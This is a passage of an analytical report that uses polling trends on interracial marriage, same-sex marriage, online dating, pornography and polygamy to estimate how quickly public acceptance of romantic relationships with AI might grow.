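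Gallup's results by age show roughly whose views on interracial marriage changed. Approval among people aged 50 and over rose from 27% in 1991 to 91% in 2021. Deaths explain part of this, because most of the over-50s of 1991 were no longer alive in 2021. But most of the people who replaced them had been between 20 and 49 in 1991, when approval was 64% among adults under 30 and 56% among those aged 30 to 49. Their approval must have risen by roughly another 30 points as they got older. Many of them therefore changed their minds, or at least changed what they were willing to tell a pollster. Even a change only in what people would tell a pollster matters for a norm, because it means that disapproving of these couples had become embarrassing, as being in such a couple once was.

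Far fewer people married across racial lines than came to approve of it. Axios' *The rise of interracial marriage* (2022) reports that interracial couples made up 3% of married couples in 1967 and 20% in 2022. These are probably shares of newlyweds, since the share among all marriages would change more slowly. Approval rose by 74 points between 1968 and 2021, while the share of interracial marriages rose by about 17 points over a similar period. The low share of Americans who would consider an AI partner, 5% to 10%, is therefore no great obstacle to acceptance of AI romance. Rising acceptance also wouldn't be good evidence that many more people were about to start an AI romance.

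### The rise of same-sex marriage and its partial reversal

Gallup's question about same-sex marriage is whether the law should recognise it as valid, "with the same rights as traditional marriages". Gallup (2026) gives the full series, from which these are selected readings:

| Date | Should be valid |
|---|---|
| March 1996 | 27% |
| May 2004 | 42% |
| May 2009 | 40% |
| May 2011 | 53% |
| May 2015 | 60% |
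| July 2015 | 58% |
| May 2022 | 71% |
| May 2023 | 71% |
| May 2024 | 69% |
| May 2025 | 68% |
| May 2026 | 65% |

Support for same-sex marriage first reached a majority in May 2011. It slipped to 48% that December and has stayed above half since November 2012. Majority support came before nationwide legalization, which followed in June 2015 with the Supreme Court's ruling in Obergefell v. Hodges. Support rose by 1.7 percentage points per year before the ruling and 1.6 per year in the seven years after it.

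Whether support for same-sex marriage rose faster than support for interracial marriage depends on the measure. Over each full rise, same-sex marriage gained more points a year (1.7, against 1.4 for interracial marriage), but interracial marriage rose faster in log-odds (0.094 a year, against 0.073). The order reverses because of the ends of the interracial series, where changes such as the move from 4% to 20% are large in log-odds. Over the middle of the scale, same-sex marriage was slightly faster on both measures. It took 26 years to go from 27% to 71% (0.073 a year in log-odds), while interracial marriage took 35 years to go from 20% to just over 70% (0.064).

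Small differences in how Gallup ran the poll could hide several years of change. In May 2004, when interviewers had already asked about gay rights and relations, 42% supported same-sex marriage. In March and July of that year, when they had not, support was 33% and 32%. The pattern was less consistent in other years, but a gap of ten points equals about six years of the trend. Two polls on AI romance could easily differ by as much if one asked about it after a series of questions on loneliness and the other asked without them.

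Backing a legal right is also different from approving of what people do with it. *The Importance of Public Meaning for Political Persuasion* (2018) disputes the common view that the 2015 victory followed a swift rise in approval of same-sex relationships, because 51% of respondents to the General Social Survey still considered them wrong. But that 51% apparently includes everyone who chose even "sometimes wrong", since Kranjac and Wagmiller report that 49.3% answered "not wrong at all" in 2014, which leaves about 51% for the other three answers. When Gallup asked an either-or question in May 2015, 63% called gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable, slightly more than the 60% who backed same-sex marriage.

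Some people support a right to something they disapprove of. In 2006, according to Rosenfeld, 41% of people who called gay sex "almost always wrong" thought same-sex marriage should be legal, compared with only 13% of those who called it "always wrong".

Support has fallen since 2023, mostly among Republicans. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) breaks the change down by party:

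| | Favour same-sex marriage, 2022 | 2026 | Gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable, 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 55% | 37% | 56% | 35% |
| Independents | 73% | 67% | 72% | 64% |
| Democrats | 87% | 87% | about 81% | 81% |

Each poll samples about a thousand people and has a margin of error of four points, so two polls could differ by nearly six points by chance. Support fell six points overall, only just more than that. But the decline is very probably real, because support dropped in three polls in a row and moral acceptance also fell, from 71% in 2022 to 62% in 2026.

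Cohort replacement cannot have caused the six-point fall in overall support. In 2026, 78% of adults under 35 supported same-sex marriage, compared with 52% of those aged 55 and over, so new adults should still have been raising overall support by a few tenths of a point a year. Support among people who were already adults must therefore have fallen by more than six points.

Gallup connects the decline with a campaign by conservative leaders against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes, but the only evidence for this is that the timing fits. Lee and Mutz, who surveyed the same 1,378 Americans in 2008, 2014 and 2016, found that support had earlier grown more among Republicans than among Democrats, who had less room to rise. People who changed their minds recently may hold their new opinion less firmly. Some supporters may also have stopped calling themselves Republicans, which would lower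 the party's figure without anyone changing their mind, but could not lower the national figure.

### How much came from people changing their minds

The sociologist Dawn Michelle Baunach was among the first to estimate how much of the rise in support for same-sex marriage came from cohort replacement and how much from people changing their minds. Baunach's analysis of 1988 to 2006 attributed about a third of the change to cohort replacement and most of the rest to people changing their minds. Rosenfeld cites it for the more cautious claim that replacement explains less than half.

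Kranjac and Wagmiller, whose method the first section described, reached a similar answer for opinions of same-sex relations, as distinct from marriage. Between 1973 and 2018, change within cohorts accounted for 57.9% of the rise and cohort replacement for 37.0%. (The method fits straight lines to a crooked trend, so the parts do not add up to exactly 100%.) Dividing their estimates by the length of each period gives the pace in points a year:

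| Period | Change within cohorts | Cohort replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | −0.26 | 0.27 |
| 1991–2002 | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| 2002–2018 | 1.31 | 0.51 |

Cohort replacement was fairly steady throughout, so whether the trend was flat or one of the fastest on record depended on how much people within each cohort changed their minds. Forecasting how fast acceptance of AI romance will rise therefore mostly means predicting whether adults will reconsider, which is harder than predicting cohort replacement.

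Newer generations were more accepting partly because they differed from older ones in things like education and religious attendance, not only because they grew up later. When Kranjac and Wagmiller controlled for these two factors, political views, family structure, race and region, the contribution of generational replacement over the full period shrank by 46%. Growing up when AI companions are common will therefore not necessarily make a generation accept AI romance.

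Rosenfeld plotted each generation separately rather than calculating a split, which shows quite precisely when attitudes turned. From 1973 to about 1990, every generation became more hostile to gay sex as it aged. Around 1992, the Silent Generation, the Baby Boomers and Generation X all started becoming less hostile, when their average ages were about 60, 40 and 20. The share of Americans who called gay sex "always wrong" fell from 77.4% in 1991 to 66.1% in 1993. Because the generations were at such different stages of life, they were presumably responding to something that affected all of them.

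Rosenfeld proposes Bill Clinton's 1992 presidential campaign as the cause. No major-party nominee had spoken up for gay people so openly before. Clinton promised to let them serve in the military and, in his acceptance speech, named them as part of one American community. People tend to take their opinions from political leaders on subjects they have no experience of, and until then those leaders had been almost uniformly hostile to gay people. Rosenfeld acknowledges that the timing does not prove the campaign was the cause. If this explanation is right, the decline in Republican support for same-sex marriage since 2022 is less surprising, because leaders who can make an opinion respectable can presumably also undo that.

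### Coming out to family and friends

In *Newsweek* surveys that Rosenfeld analysed, the share of Americans who said they had a gay or lesbian friend or acquaintance rose from 22.6% in 1985 to 67.0% by 2008. The number of gay people cannot have tripled in 23 years, so almost all of the increase came from gay people coming out to those who already knew them. Rosenfeld gives the AIDS crisis as one reason more of them came out. Gay men whose partners were dying found that they had no right to visit them in hospital or inherit from them, and they could not organise to change this while staying hidden.

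Coming out is an unusually effective form of contact between groups because people already like the person when they learn that he or she is gay. Someone whose brother or colleague comes out has to fit that fact into an existing opinion of him, whereas a white person who meets a Black person sees the difference immediately and may judge them by it from the start.

It is hard to show that contact changed opinions, because gay people may have come out to those they expected to react kindly. But after Rosenfeld controlled for party, generation, region and other known predictors of support, having a gay friend or acquaintance still raised a person's chance of supporting same-sex marriage, for example from 35% to 53%.

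Lee and Mutz's panel is better evidence because it compares people with their earlier selves, which rules out stable traits, such as a tolerant temperament, as an explanation. Panellists who went from having no gay friend or relative to having one became over 20 points more likely to support full marriage rights and 18 points less likely to oppose any legal recognition. Lee and Mutz also tested whether people changed their views first and only then heard from gay friends, and contact still had an effect. The Society Pages cites a 2013 Pew survey in which about a third of people who had changed their minds said they did so because they knew someone gay.

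A large effect on individuals may change national opinion little if few people experience it. Between 2008 and 2016, the share of panellists with a gay friend or relative rose from 64.0% to 71.3%. With an effect of 20 points, that 7.3-point increase would account for about 1.5 points of the panel's 13-point rise in support. All the causes Lee and Mutz measured, including weaker religious commitment and more education, together explain about 30% of the rise.

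Contact probably mattered more in the earlier period. If the 44-point increase in acquaintance with gay people between 1985 and 2008 had the same effect per person, it added about nine points to national support. In Rosenfeld's data, support rose by 27 points between 1988 and 2008, so contact could account for about a third of that. This rough estimate ignores indirect effects, such as a woman with a gay son persuading her sister.

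Any such effect was also slow to appear. The share of Americans with a gay friend or acquaintance passed half around 1995, and the share who approved of same-sex marriage passed half around 2012, 17 years later. Rosenfeld infers that contact slowly changed opinion. That is plausible, but two steadily rising trends will match at some lag even if they are unrelated, so the 17 years should not be used to forecast how long other norms will take to change.

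### What the 2015 ruling changed

In *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (2017), the psychologists Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck used two designs to test whether the Obergefell decision changed people's own opinions of same-sex marriage or only their beliefs about other people's.

*Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms* (Princeton University, 2017) first reports an experiment with 1,673 participants, run before the Court's ruling on same-sex marriage. Some participants read an invented expert opinion that the Court would very likely rule in favour of same-sex marriage, and others read that this was very unlikely. Those told that a favourable ruling was likely thought that more Americans supported same-sex marriage, and were also more favourable to it themselves.

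For the second, Tankard and Paluck surveyed 1,063 other people five times between March and late July 2015, before and after the actual ruling. Right after the ruling, participants' estimates of how many Americans supported same-sex marriage jumped, and so did their belief that support would keep growing. The change lasted at least some weeks and appeared among both liberals and conservatives. Participants' own opinions did not reliably change, which fits well with Gallup's readings of 60% support in May and 58% in July.

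Personal attitudes changed in the experiment but not after the real ruling, because the experiment's participants answered just after reading a single message, with nothing to counter it. By June 2015, most Americans had heard years of argument about same-sex marriage, and many expected the ruling. Tankard told the Association for Psychological Science that personal opinions are connected to other views, such as religious ones, which keep them from changing. The response to the real ruling is better evidence than the experiment of what a court can change.

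The size of the jump is less clear. The research team's article in Behavioral Scientist, *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?*, describes it as twice the rise in personal support over the previous 15 years. That can hardly be right, because Gallup's figure rose by 26 points in that time, which would make the jump 52 points. The team probably means twice the average yearly rise, which would be three or four points.

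A later ruling suggests that the celebrations of the 2015 same-sex marriage decision may have changed Americans' perceptions of public opinion more than the Court's authority did. In 2022 the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, which most Americans wanted to keep. *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, by Clark, Paluck and colleagues, reports surveys of Americans taken before a draft leaked, after the leak and after the final ruling. Personal views on whether abortion should be legal barely changed. The perception that Americans support legal abortion rose by about two points after the ruling, even though the ruling restricted abortion rights. The paper attributes this rise to the heavy coverage of people who objected.

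State laws may have had more effect on people's own attitudes. Anti-gay bias declined more sharply in states that legalised same-sex marriage themselves, according to the McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S.* Inverse reports that bias had also been falling in the 15 states that had not done so before Obergefell, but rose there after the federal ruling. Eric Hehman, one of the researchers, suspected that this backlash later faded. Opinion was presumably already moving fastest in the states that acted on their own, so only part of the difference can be due to their laws.

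Local laws could also change opinion more directly, by increasing contact with gay people. After Massachusetts legalised same-sex marriage in 2004, nearly every legislative district had married same-sex couples in it. Campaigners introduced these couples to their legislators, some of whom had never knowingly spoken to a gay person. Rosenfeld credits these meetings with helping to defeat an attempt to overturn the decision.

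### How far the analogy to AI romance goes

AI romance has some of the features that made these changes possible. It is private and affects other people about as little as a neighbour's marriage does. Users can avoid stigma by keeping quiet, as gay people could, so a wave of disclosure is possible. The starting numbers are also similar. In the late 1960s, about 3% of marriages were interracial and 20% of Americans approved of them. Today, 2% to 3% of American adults have romantic chats with AI in a six-month period, and 17% of CIP's worldwide sample find AI romance acceptable. The match is a coincidence, but the history of interracial marriage shows that a practice this rare and unpopular need not stay unpopular.

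The analogy between interracial marriage and AI relationships is weaker on age. In 1991, approval of interracial marriage was 37 points higher among adults under 30 than among those aged 50 and over, a gap large enough for cohort replacement to keep raising average approval for decades. Young people are also more hopeful about AI companions than older people, but they judge AI romance more harshly on several measures, so cohort replacement may not add a steady half-point a year.

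Contact might not work the same way either. When a friend came out, people learned that someone they already respected was gay, and they often met the friend's partner and saw an ordinary couple. When a friend admits to loving a chatbot, people can't get to know the partner in the same way, so they will judge mainly by how the friend seems to be doing, such as whether a lonely man has cheered up or stopped going out. Young adults are the most likely to know a user, and more of them think chatbots hurt lonely people than think chatbots help. More disclosure could harden opinion as easily as soften it, depending on how the relationships affect people.

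A more basic difference is that AI romance has no second person whose equal rights are at stake. In Loving and Obergefell, states had refused to treat some couples as they treated others, and opponents had to explain why those couples deserved less. Campaigners for same-sex marriage tested their messages on undecided voters and won by appealing to love and commitment, which most people already valued in their own marriages. People with AI partners can also appeal to love, but nobody forbids their relationships, and a chatbot is not a citizen whom the law has wronged. Their remaining arguments, personal liberty and relief from loneliness, give AI romance a smaller argument advantage than equality gave same-sex marriage. If people came to believe that AI systems have interests of their own, the relationship would have a second party, but people might then ask whether a product designed to please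 its user can refuse.

Every AI romance also involves a company. Supporters of same-sex marriage won with less money than their opponents. In the early 1990s, the main national groups opposing gay rights had more than ten times the revenue of the main groups supporting them, and in 2010 they still had about three times as much. AI companies are far richer than any gay rights group was, and they can advertise, lobby and improve the product. But making money from romance also makes them easier to criticize, because attacking a firm for charging someone a monthly fee to feel loved is much less awkward than attacking two people for being in love.

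These differences matter most for the speed of change. Same-sex marriage gained acceptance so fast because large numbers of adults reconsidered when people they knew asked for equal treatment, and AI romance has no close substitute for that request. The pace of same-sex marriage is therefore better treated as near the upper end of how fast norms about AI romance could change than as the expected pace.

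## Online dating

Online dating gives some idea of how fast a norm about intimacy can change when a product drives the change instead of a rights campaign. It needed only software and customers, whereas same-sex couples could not marry until courts and legislatures acted. Companies sold it, people could try it discreetly, and many early users were embarrassed to admit to it, much like people with AI partners now.

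### How many couples meet online

The best record of online dating's use comes from How Couples Meet and Stay Together, a survey project that asks Americans to write about how they met their partner. *Disintermediating your friends* (Rosenfeld, Thomas and Hausen, 2019) combined the project's 2009 and 2017 surveys, which covered about 5,400 heterosexual couples, and sorted the couples by the year they met. The share who met online rose from 2% of couples who met in 1995 to 39% of those who met in 2017. Around 2013, meeting online overtook meeting through friends, which had been the most common way since the Second World War.

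The growth was uneven. The table adds a figure of 5% for 2000, which Vice took from the same project:

| Period | Share of new couples who met online | Points per year | Log-odds rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | 2% to 5% | 0.6 | 0.19 |
| 2000–2005 | 5% to about 22% | 3.4 | 0.34 |
| 2005–2009 | about 22% throughout | 0 | 0 |
| 2009–2017 | 22% to 39% | 2.1 | 0.10 |

Each rise followed a new technology. Graphical web browsers arrived in 1994 and 1995, and smartphones spread after 2007. Phone apps account for at least half of the growth between 2010 and 2017. A forecaster with only the 2009 survey could reasonably have reached the badly mistaken conclusion that online dating had peaked among heterosexuals.

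Same-sex couples adopted online dating earlier and more widely than heterosexual couples. About 65% of same-sex couples who met in 2017 met online, much the same as in the 2009 survey. They have fewer potential partners nearby, so access to a large pool of strangers helps them more. They seem to have used online dating more because they needed it than because the public approved of it.

These are shares of new couples, so they are much higher than the share of all adults who have had a relationship that began online. *The Virtues and Downsides of Online Dating*, a Pew report (Anderson, Vogels and Turner, 2020), found that in October 2019, 12% of US adults had married or been in a committed relationship with someone they met through a dating site or app.

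The project questioned its 2017 respondents again in 2020 and 2022. *Most American Couples Meet Online, Survey Shows*, an article in Focus on the Family's Daily Citizen, reports that more than 50% of couples who met in 2021 met online. That probably overstates the trend. Very few people in the sample can have met a partner in 2021, because the 2022 follow-up reached only 1,722 people and, as Rosenfeld (2025) found in *Singleness and The Pandemic Dating Recession*, the pandemic made new relationships much harder to start. Those who did meet a partner that year also had fewer chances than usual to meet anyone in a bar or an office.

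"Online" in this series also includes social media and forums. Rosenfeld told The Atlantic that dating apps alone account for 25% to 30% of couples, and that this share has been fairly steady since 2017. Global Dating Insights, a trade publication, reports a similar 27% for dating sites and apps among nearly 17,000 couples who married in 2024 or planned to in 2025, though all were from a wedding-planning platform. So the share of couples who meet through dating apps has probably levelled off, even if other kinds of online meeting are still growing.

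Pew has separately counted people who have ever used online dating, but its series has several breaks. The most recent figure comes from another pollster, SSRS (2026), which surveyed 2,012 adults in January 2026.

| Year | Have ever used it | Base | Break since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 11% | Internet users | |
| 2013 | 11% | Internet users | The 2005 question may have been broader |
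| 2013 | 11% | All adults | Adds phone apps, and people who are offline |
| 2015 | 15% | All adults | None |
| 2019 | 30% | All adults | New wording, and a web panel instead of phone calls |
| 2022 | 30% | All adults | None |
| 2026 | 37% | All adults | Different pollster |

The Society Pages criticises the 2005 question as double-barrelled and broad enough to include general social networks such as Facebook. If so, the 11% for 2005 is too high and hides a real rise by 2013. The doubling between 2015 and 2019 is also suspect, because people admit embarrassing things more readily on a screen than to an interviewer. Use certainly grew in those years, but a yearly rate calculated from those two figures would be unreliable.

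### What Americans thought of it

Pew Research Center asked the same opinion questions in three telephone surveys. Its *Topline Questionnaire* (2016) gives the exact wording and all three sets of results. The first four rows below cover internet users, the only group with figures for all three years, and the last two cover all adults.

| | Late 2005 | May 2013 | Mid-2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online dating is a good way to meet people: agree | 44% | 59% | 62% |
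| The same statement: disagree | 44% | 34% | 32% |
| People who use online dating sites are desperate: agree | 29% | 21% | 19% |
| The same statement: disagree | 61% | 73% | 74% |
| Know someone who has used online dating | 31% | 42% | 41% |
| Know someone who found a spouse or long-term partner that way | 15% | 29% | 29% |

Over the whole period, the share of people who agreed that online dating is a good way to meet people rose by 1.9 points a year, or 0.076 a year in log-odds. Support for same-sex marriage rose at almost the same rate in Gallup's polls (0.073). The share who believed that users of online dating are desperate fell by 1.0 point a year (0.057 in log-odds).

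Undecided respondents raise the first rate, while growth in the internet population may lower it. In 2005, 11% said they did not know whether online dating was a good way to meet people, compared with 6% in 2015, so part of the rise came from people forming an opinion for the first time. Without the undecided, agreement went from 50% to 66%, a log-odds rate of 0.068. Internet users made up 70% of the people Pew interviewed in 2005, based on the sample sizes in *Online Dating* (Madden and Lenhart, 2006), and 87% of adults in 2015. Those who came online later were probably more sceptical, since the 2015 figures imply that only about 40% of adults who were still offline thought online dating was a good way to meet people. The rise among people who were already online in 2005 may therefore have been somewhat larger than the table shows.

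Nearly all the improvement came before 2013. Later changes are within sampling error, and the share of all adults who called online dating users desperate was 23% in both 2013 and 2015.

Surveys don't provide a usable trend in how many people think online dating is dangerous. In 2005, 66% of internet users agreed that it is dangerous because it puts personal information online (Pew Research Center). In 2015, 56% agreed that it is more dangerous than other ways of meeting people. These figures aren't comparable, because someone could easily agree with one statement and not the other.

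### Whether use or approval came first

Online dating became common before most internet users approved of it. By 2005, when Pew asked for opinions, the share of new heterosexual couples who met through online dating had risen from almost none to about a fifth, but internet users were evenly split on whether it was a good way to meet people. The survey data begin ten years after the first dating sites, so they miss the period when the stigma was probably worst. In The Atlantic's *The 5 Years That Changed Dating*, an editor of the *New York Times* wedding column recalled that in the 1990s couples who had met through personal advertisements, a printed forerunner of dating profiles, admitted it "often sheepishly".

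Opinion then improved between 2005 and 2013, even though the share of new couples meeting online was flat for the first half of that period. The share of people who knew a couple who had met online nearly doubled by 2013 and then stalled, as opinion did. Three data points cannot establish a cause, but they fit Rosenfeld and colleagues' explanation that the stigma waned as people came to know others who had found partners online. Knowing a gay friend or relative had a similar effect on support for same-sex marriage.

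Personal experience explains much less. In 2015, 80% of people who had used online dating called it a good way to meet people, compared with 55% of those who had not (Pew Research Center, 2016). But users were only 15% of adults, so most of the people who approved of online dating had never tried it. If users had shared the non-users' opinion, national approval would have been 55% instead of 59%.

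Lower stigma may have helped the second surge in use, after 2009, though smartphones are enough to explain its timing. The sequence suggests that use of AI for romance could grow for a decade before opinion catches up. It also suggests that low acceptance today is weak evidence that use will stay low.

### Once it was common

By 2019, when Pew next surveyed online dating in depth, many people were using it without much enjoying it. Among those who had used it in the past year, 45% said it had left them more frustrated than hopeful, and 28% said the reverse. Among female users aged 18 to 34, 60% said someone had kept contacting them after they said they were not interested.

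The share of adults who thought dating sites and apps were a safe way to meet people fell from 53% in 2019 to 48% in 2022, according to Pew Research Center's *From Looking for Love to Swiping the Field*. Users' opinions did not change, so the fall came from people who had never tried online dating, presumably because of what they had read or heard. In the same survey, 60% of adults wanted companies to run background checks on everyone who creates a profile.

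In 2026, SSRS found that 57% of respondents considered it safe to meet someone in person after matching with them. Pew had asked about the safety of the sites and apps themselves, so the SSRS result is not evidence of a recovery.

The industry has struggled too. In early 2024, MPR News' *The dating app paradox* described falling share prices at Match Group and Bumble, departing users and a failure to attract Generation Z. Surveys show less of a decline. In 2026, 51% of adults under 30 had ever used online dating, up from 48% in 2019. Among those aged 30 to 49, the figure rose from 38% to 53%, probably largely because people who had used the apps in their twenties had moved into this age group. About 5% of all adults were current users in 2019 and 6% in 2026. The share of people who have ever used online dating can keep rising for years while the number of active users hardly changes, and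 forecasters should expect the same of AI romance.

None of this seems to have revived the stigma against couples who met online. In 2019, 54% of adults said relationships that start online are just as successful as those that start in person, and in 2026, 58% told SSRS the same. The share who think they are less successful barely changed, from 38% to 37%. The share who say online dating has had neither a positive nor a negative effect on relationships grew from 50% to 59% between 2019 and 2022, which may be a sign that the norm has settled.

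Researchers disagree about whether relationships that begin online are as successful as others. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that how American couples met made no difference to how long their relationships lasted or how good they were. A survey of more than 6,600 people in 50 countries, led by Marta Kowal of the University of Wrocław, found slightly lower satisfaction and commitment among couples who met online (Global Dating Insights' *Online Dating Expands Global Reach, Half of Couples Now Meet Online*). Even if Kowal's result is right, the difference is too small for a friend or parent to notice in any one couple.

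### The argument from online dating to AI partners

*The robots are here and the pleasure seekers are going to fall* (Dehnert and Van Ouytsel, 2023), an article by two communication researchers that Fortune republished from The Conversation, uses online dating to argue that AI romance may become normal. Less than a decade earlier, they write, many couples who met online made up a story about how they met. Online dating is now mainstream, so they conclude that conventions about romance can change quickly. They add that AI is improving fast and that people already form deep attachments to it. Replika users, for example, grieved when the company changed how their companions behaved. The researchers write that norms "may well evolve" to include love and sex with machines, and that such relationships will probably become more common.

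Opinion of online dating did change about as fast as opinion of same-sex marriage, and without any campaign. But the article exaggerates how disapproved of online dating used to be and how prevalent it is now. In 2013, a decade before the article appeared, 59% of internet users already thought online dating was a good way to meet people, and only 21% thought its users were desperate. Apps now account for little more than a quarter of new couples, so people who met their partner some other way are not "outliers", as the article calls them.

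A larger problem with the comparison is that online dating never required people to accept a new kind of partner. A dating site introduces two people and then plays no part in the relationship, so parents who meet their daughter's boyfriend are judging him and not the site. In AI romance the software is the partner, so whatever people dislike about it is still there after five years. In the Oxford-led experiment on relational norms, Americans specifically resisted love and sex with an AI, and no equivalent of meeting the parents would remove that objection.

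Online dating did require people to accept something new. Friends and relatives used to vouch for a partner, but of the couples in the 2017 survey who met online, about 89% had been complete strangers. Parents had to get used to a daughter meeting a man nobody knew, and people came to accept this. But the worry was about risk, and it mostly ended once the family had met him.

Online daters could see each other in a way that people with AI partners cannot. Among online daters in 2019, 63% had come across the profile of someone they already knew, which showed them that ordinary people were doing it. People with AI partners never come across each other this way, and may go on overestimating how much others disapprove. A dating site also becomes more useful as more people join, and as introductions through friends became rarer, single people who disliked the apps had more reason to use them anyway.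 A chatbot is about as good a partner however many other people use one, and refusing to use it doesn't make it harder for a single person to find a human partner.

The analogy works better for one part of the stigma, the assumption that only lonely or desperate people want AI romance. In 2005, 29% of internet users thought this of online daters. That belief can fade as more ordinary people turn out to be users. Dehnert and Van Ouytsel cite early research in which users of romantic and sexual machines differed only slightly from non-users. They also concede that the stigma is stronger for romantic AI than for other sexual technology, and that it could hold back adoption.

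Acceptance of online dating also started higher, at 44% of internet users when Pew first measured it, compared with 17% for AI romance in CIP's worldwide sample. Timing may explain some of the gap, since Pew's first reading came a decade after dating sites appeared and ChatGPT is only four years old. Even so, online dating faced an easier objection and had more ways to overcome it, so its log-odds rate of 0.076 a year belongs in the optimistic case of a projection for AI romance, not the central one.

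## Pornography, polygamy and human cloning

Interracial marriage, same-sex marriage and online dating all became widely accepted, so a forecaster who looks only at them will expect the same of AI romance. Gallup's questions about morality include some practices that did not become widely accepted. Every May since 2001, Gallup has telephoned about a thousand American adults and read them a list of practices, now 20 items long. It asks whether they personally believe each one is "morally acceptable or morally wrong", regardless of whether they think it should be legal. This is close to the definition of acceptance used for AI romance.

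### Practices that started out unpopular

Seven of the 20 practices had acceptance below one-third when Gallup first asked about them. None has ever reached half.

| Practice | First reading | Highest reading | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extramarital affairs | 7% (2001) | 12% (2023) | 7% |
| Cloning humans | 7% (2001) | 16% (2018) | 9% |
| Polygamy | 7% (2003) | 23% (2022 to 2024) | 19% |
| Suicide | 13% (2001) | 22% (2022 and 2024) | about 20% (2025) |
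| Pornography | 30% (2011) | 43% (2018) | 31% |
| Cloning animals | 31% (2001) | 40% (2018) | 27% |
| Sex between teenagers | 32% (2013) | 46% (2022) | 35% |

The 2026 figures for affairs, human cloning, polygamy and pornography come from Catholic World Report's *Social acceptance of birth control, kids outside of marriage decreases in 2026* (2026). The other 2026 figures come from Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*.

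AI romance, which 17% of CIP's worldwide sample find acceptable, would fit on this list, and the list gives little reason to expect majority acceptance soon. But it has only seven cases, and Gallup has followed them for only 13 to 25 years, while approval of interracial marriage took almost thirty years to rise from 20% to a clear majority. Gallup also chooses subjects that people still argue about, so it tends to miss practices that became accepted without much dispute. It added in-vitro fertilisation (IVF) to its survey only in 2024, when 82% already found it acceptable.

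### Pornography

In 2011, 30% of Americans called pornography morally acceptable and 66% called it wrong. Acceptance reached 41% in 2022 and then fell every year, to 31% in 2026, when 64% called it wrong according to Zeale (2026), a news site. The net gain over fifteen years is one point. (The 43% in 2018 came between readings of 36% and 37%, so it was probably a fluke.)

Estimates of how many people use pornography depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the 2022 General Social Survey, 43% of men said they had seen "an X-rated movie" in the past year, but 65% said they had looked at pornography when the question mentioned websites, books and photographs (Way, Grubbs and Kraus, 2026, *The Landscape of Pornography Use by Men in the United States*). The second figure is more believable, since few people would call a clip on their phone an X-rated movie. The Institute for Family Studies'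 *How Prevalent Is Pornography?* reports that 27% of adults had used pornography in the past month (44% of men and 11% of women) and 58% had used it at some point in their lives.

About two-thirds of American men use pornography in a given year, and at least a quarter of all adults do in a given month. These figures are self-reported and, if anything, too low, because the subject is embarrassing. *Increase in the Prevalence of Online Pornography Use*, a Polish analysis that did not rely on self-reports, found that 36% of internet users viewed pornography online in October 2016, up from 30% in October 2004.

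Some Americans must watch pornography despite thinking it morally wrong. *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* (Evans and Corichi, 2026), a Pew report on surveys from spring 2025, found that 47% of men call viewing pornography morally wrong. If 65% of men use it, the two groups add up to 112%, so at least 12% of men, or nearly one in five male users, belong to both. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from surveys three years apart, and the true overlap could be much larger. Still, the figures are consistent with most users having no moral objection, even though a majority of Americans, including most women, disapprove.

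That disapproval is also weaker than Gallup's figures suggest. When Pew offered "not a moral issue" as a third answer, 32% chose it for pornography, while 15% said acceptable and 52% said wrong. So 47% had no moral objection, compared with the 35% who told Gallup two months later that pornography was acceptable. Gallup records "not a moral issue" only when people volunteer it, which hardly anyone does. Most of Pew's respondents also answered online instead of by phone, which probably made them franker. A poll on AI romance with only two answers could likewise miss many people who don't care.

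People disapprove of pornography even though they know it is common. If anything, they overestimate how much of it others watch. In a study covered by PsyPost, Americans guessed that the average man views it two or three times a month, while men reported about once a month. In the terms of the first section, the empirical expectation is well established, but the normative one never followed. Unlike online dating, pornography doesn't lead to marriages that could win over sceptical relatives.

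In Pew's survey, 45% of adults under 50 called pornography wrong, compared with 67% of those aged 65 and over. If that gap is generational and has existed all along, cohort replacement should have raised acceptance by about five points since 2011. Gallup found almost no gain, so on those assumptions, people who were already adults must have become less accepting, offsetting nearly all of the expected increase.

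Some of the movement is among young people. The Survey Center on American Life's *Young Men Increasingly Support Restrictions on Online Pornography* (2025) reports that the share of men aged 18 to 24 who wanted online pornography to be harder to access rose from 43% in 2021 to nearly two-thirds in 2025. PRRI's *Americans’ Views on Pornography* (2025), from a survey of more than 5,000 adults, found that 57% of Millennials and 50% of Gen Z think pornography should be legal in most or all cases. Unpartnered Gen Z adults are also more opposed to AI partners than unpartnered Millennials are.

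### Polygamy

Acceptance of polygamy rose from 7% in 2003 to 23% in 2022, then fell to 21% in 2025 and 19% in 2026, when 77% called it wrong.

Part of the early rise in acceptance of polygamy may come from a change in Gallup's wording. Until 2010 Gallup described polygamy as "one husband has more than one wife", and from 2011 as "a married person has more than one spouse". Acceptance rose from 7% to 11% that year, the largest one-year gain in the series. In Gallup's *Understanding the Increase in Moral Acceptability of Polygamy* (2020), the pollster Frank Newport argues that the wording was probably not a factor, because acceptance kept rising afterwards. The later rise shows that something else also raised acceptance, but it doesn't rule out that the new wording caused the 2011 increase, so it is safer to start the trend in 2011.

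Measured that way, acceptance rose from 11% to 23% in eleven years, or 0.080 a year in log-odds, slightly faster than same-sex marriage (0.073). A forecaster who extended that trend in 2022 would have predicted 29% by 2026 and a majority around 2037. Gallup's 2026 figure was ten points below the predicted 29%. The rise stopped before acceptance reached the steep part of the curve. An early rise in acceptance of AI romance, say from 17% to 25%, would therefore be weak evidence that a majority would eventually accept it.

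One of Newport's three explanations for the growing acceptance of polygamy is that television series such as *Big Love* and *Sister Wives* made polygamous households look more routine, though Newport had no count of such portrayals and no measure of their effect. Another is the decline of marriage, because unmarried people are more accepting. The married share of adults fell by 4 points between 2003–2006 and 2018–2020, and unmarried people were 10 points more accepting by the end, so the decline directly explains only about 0.4 points of the 13-point rise. Acceptance rose mainly because unmarried people and young adults changed their views. Among young adults, it went from 9% to 34%.

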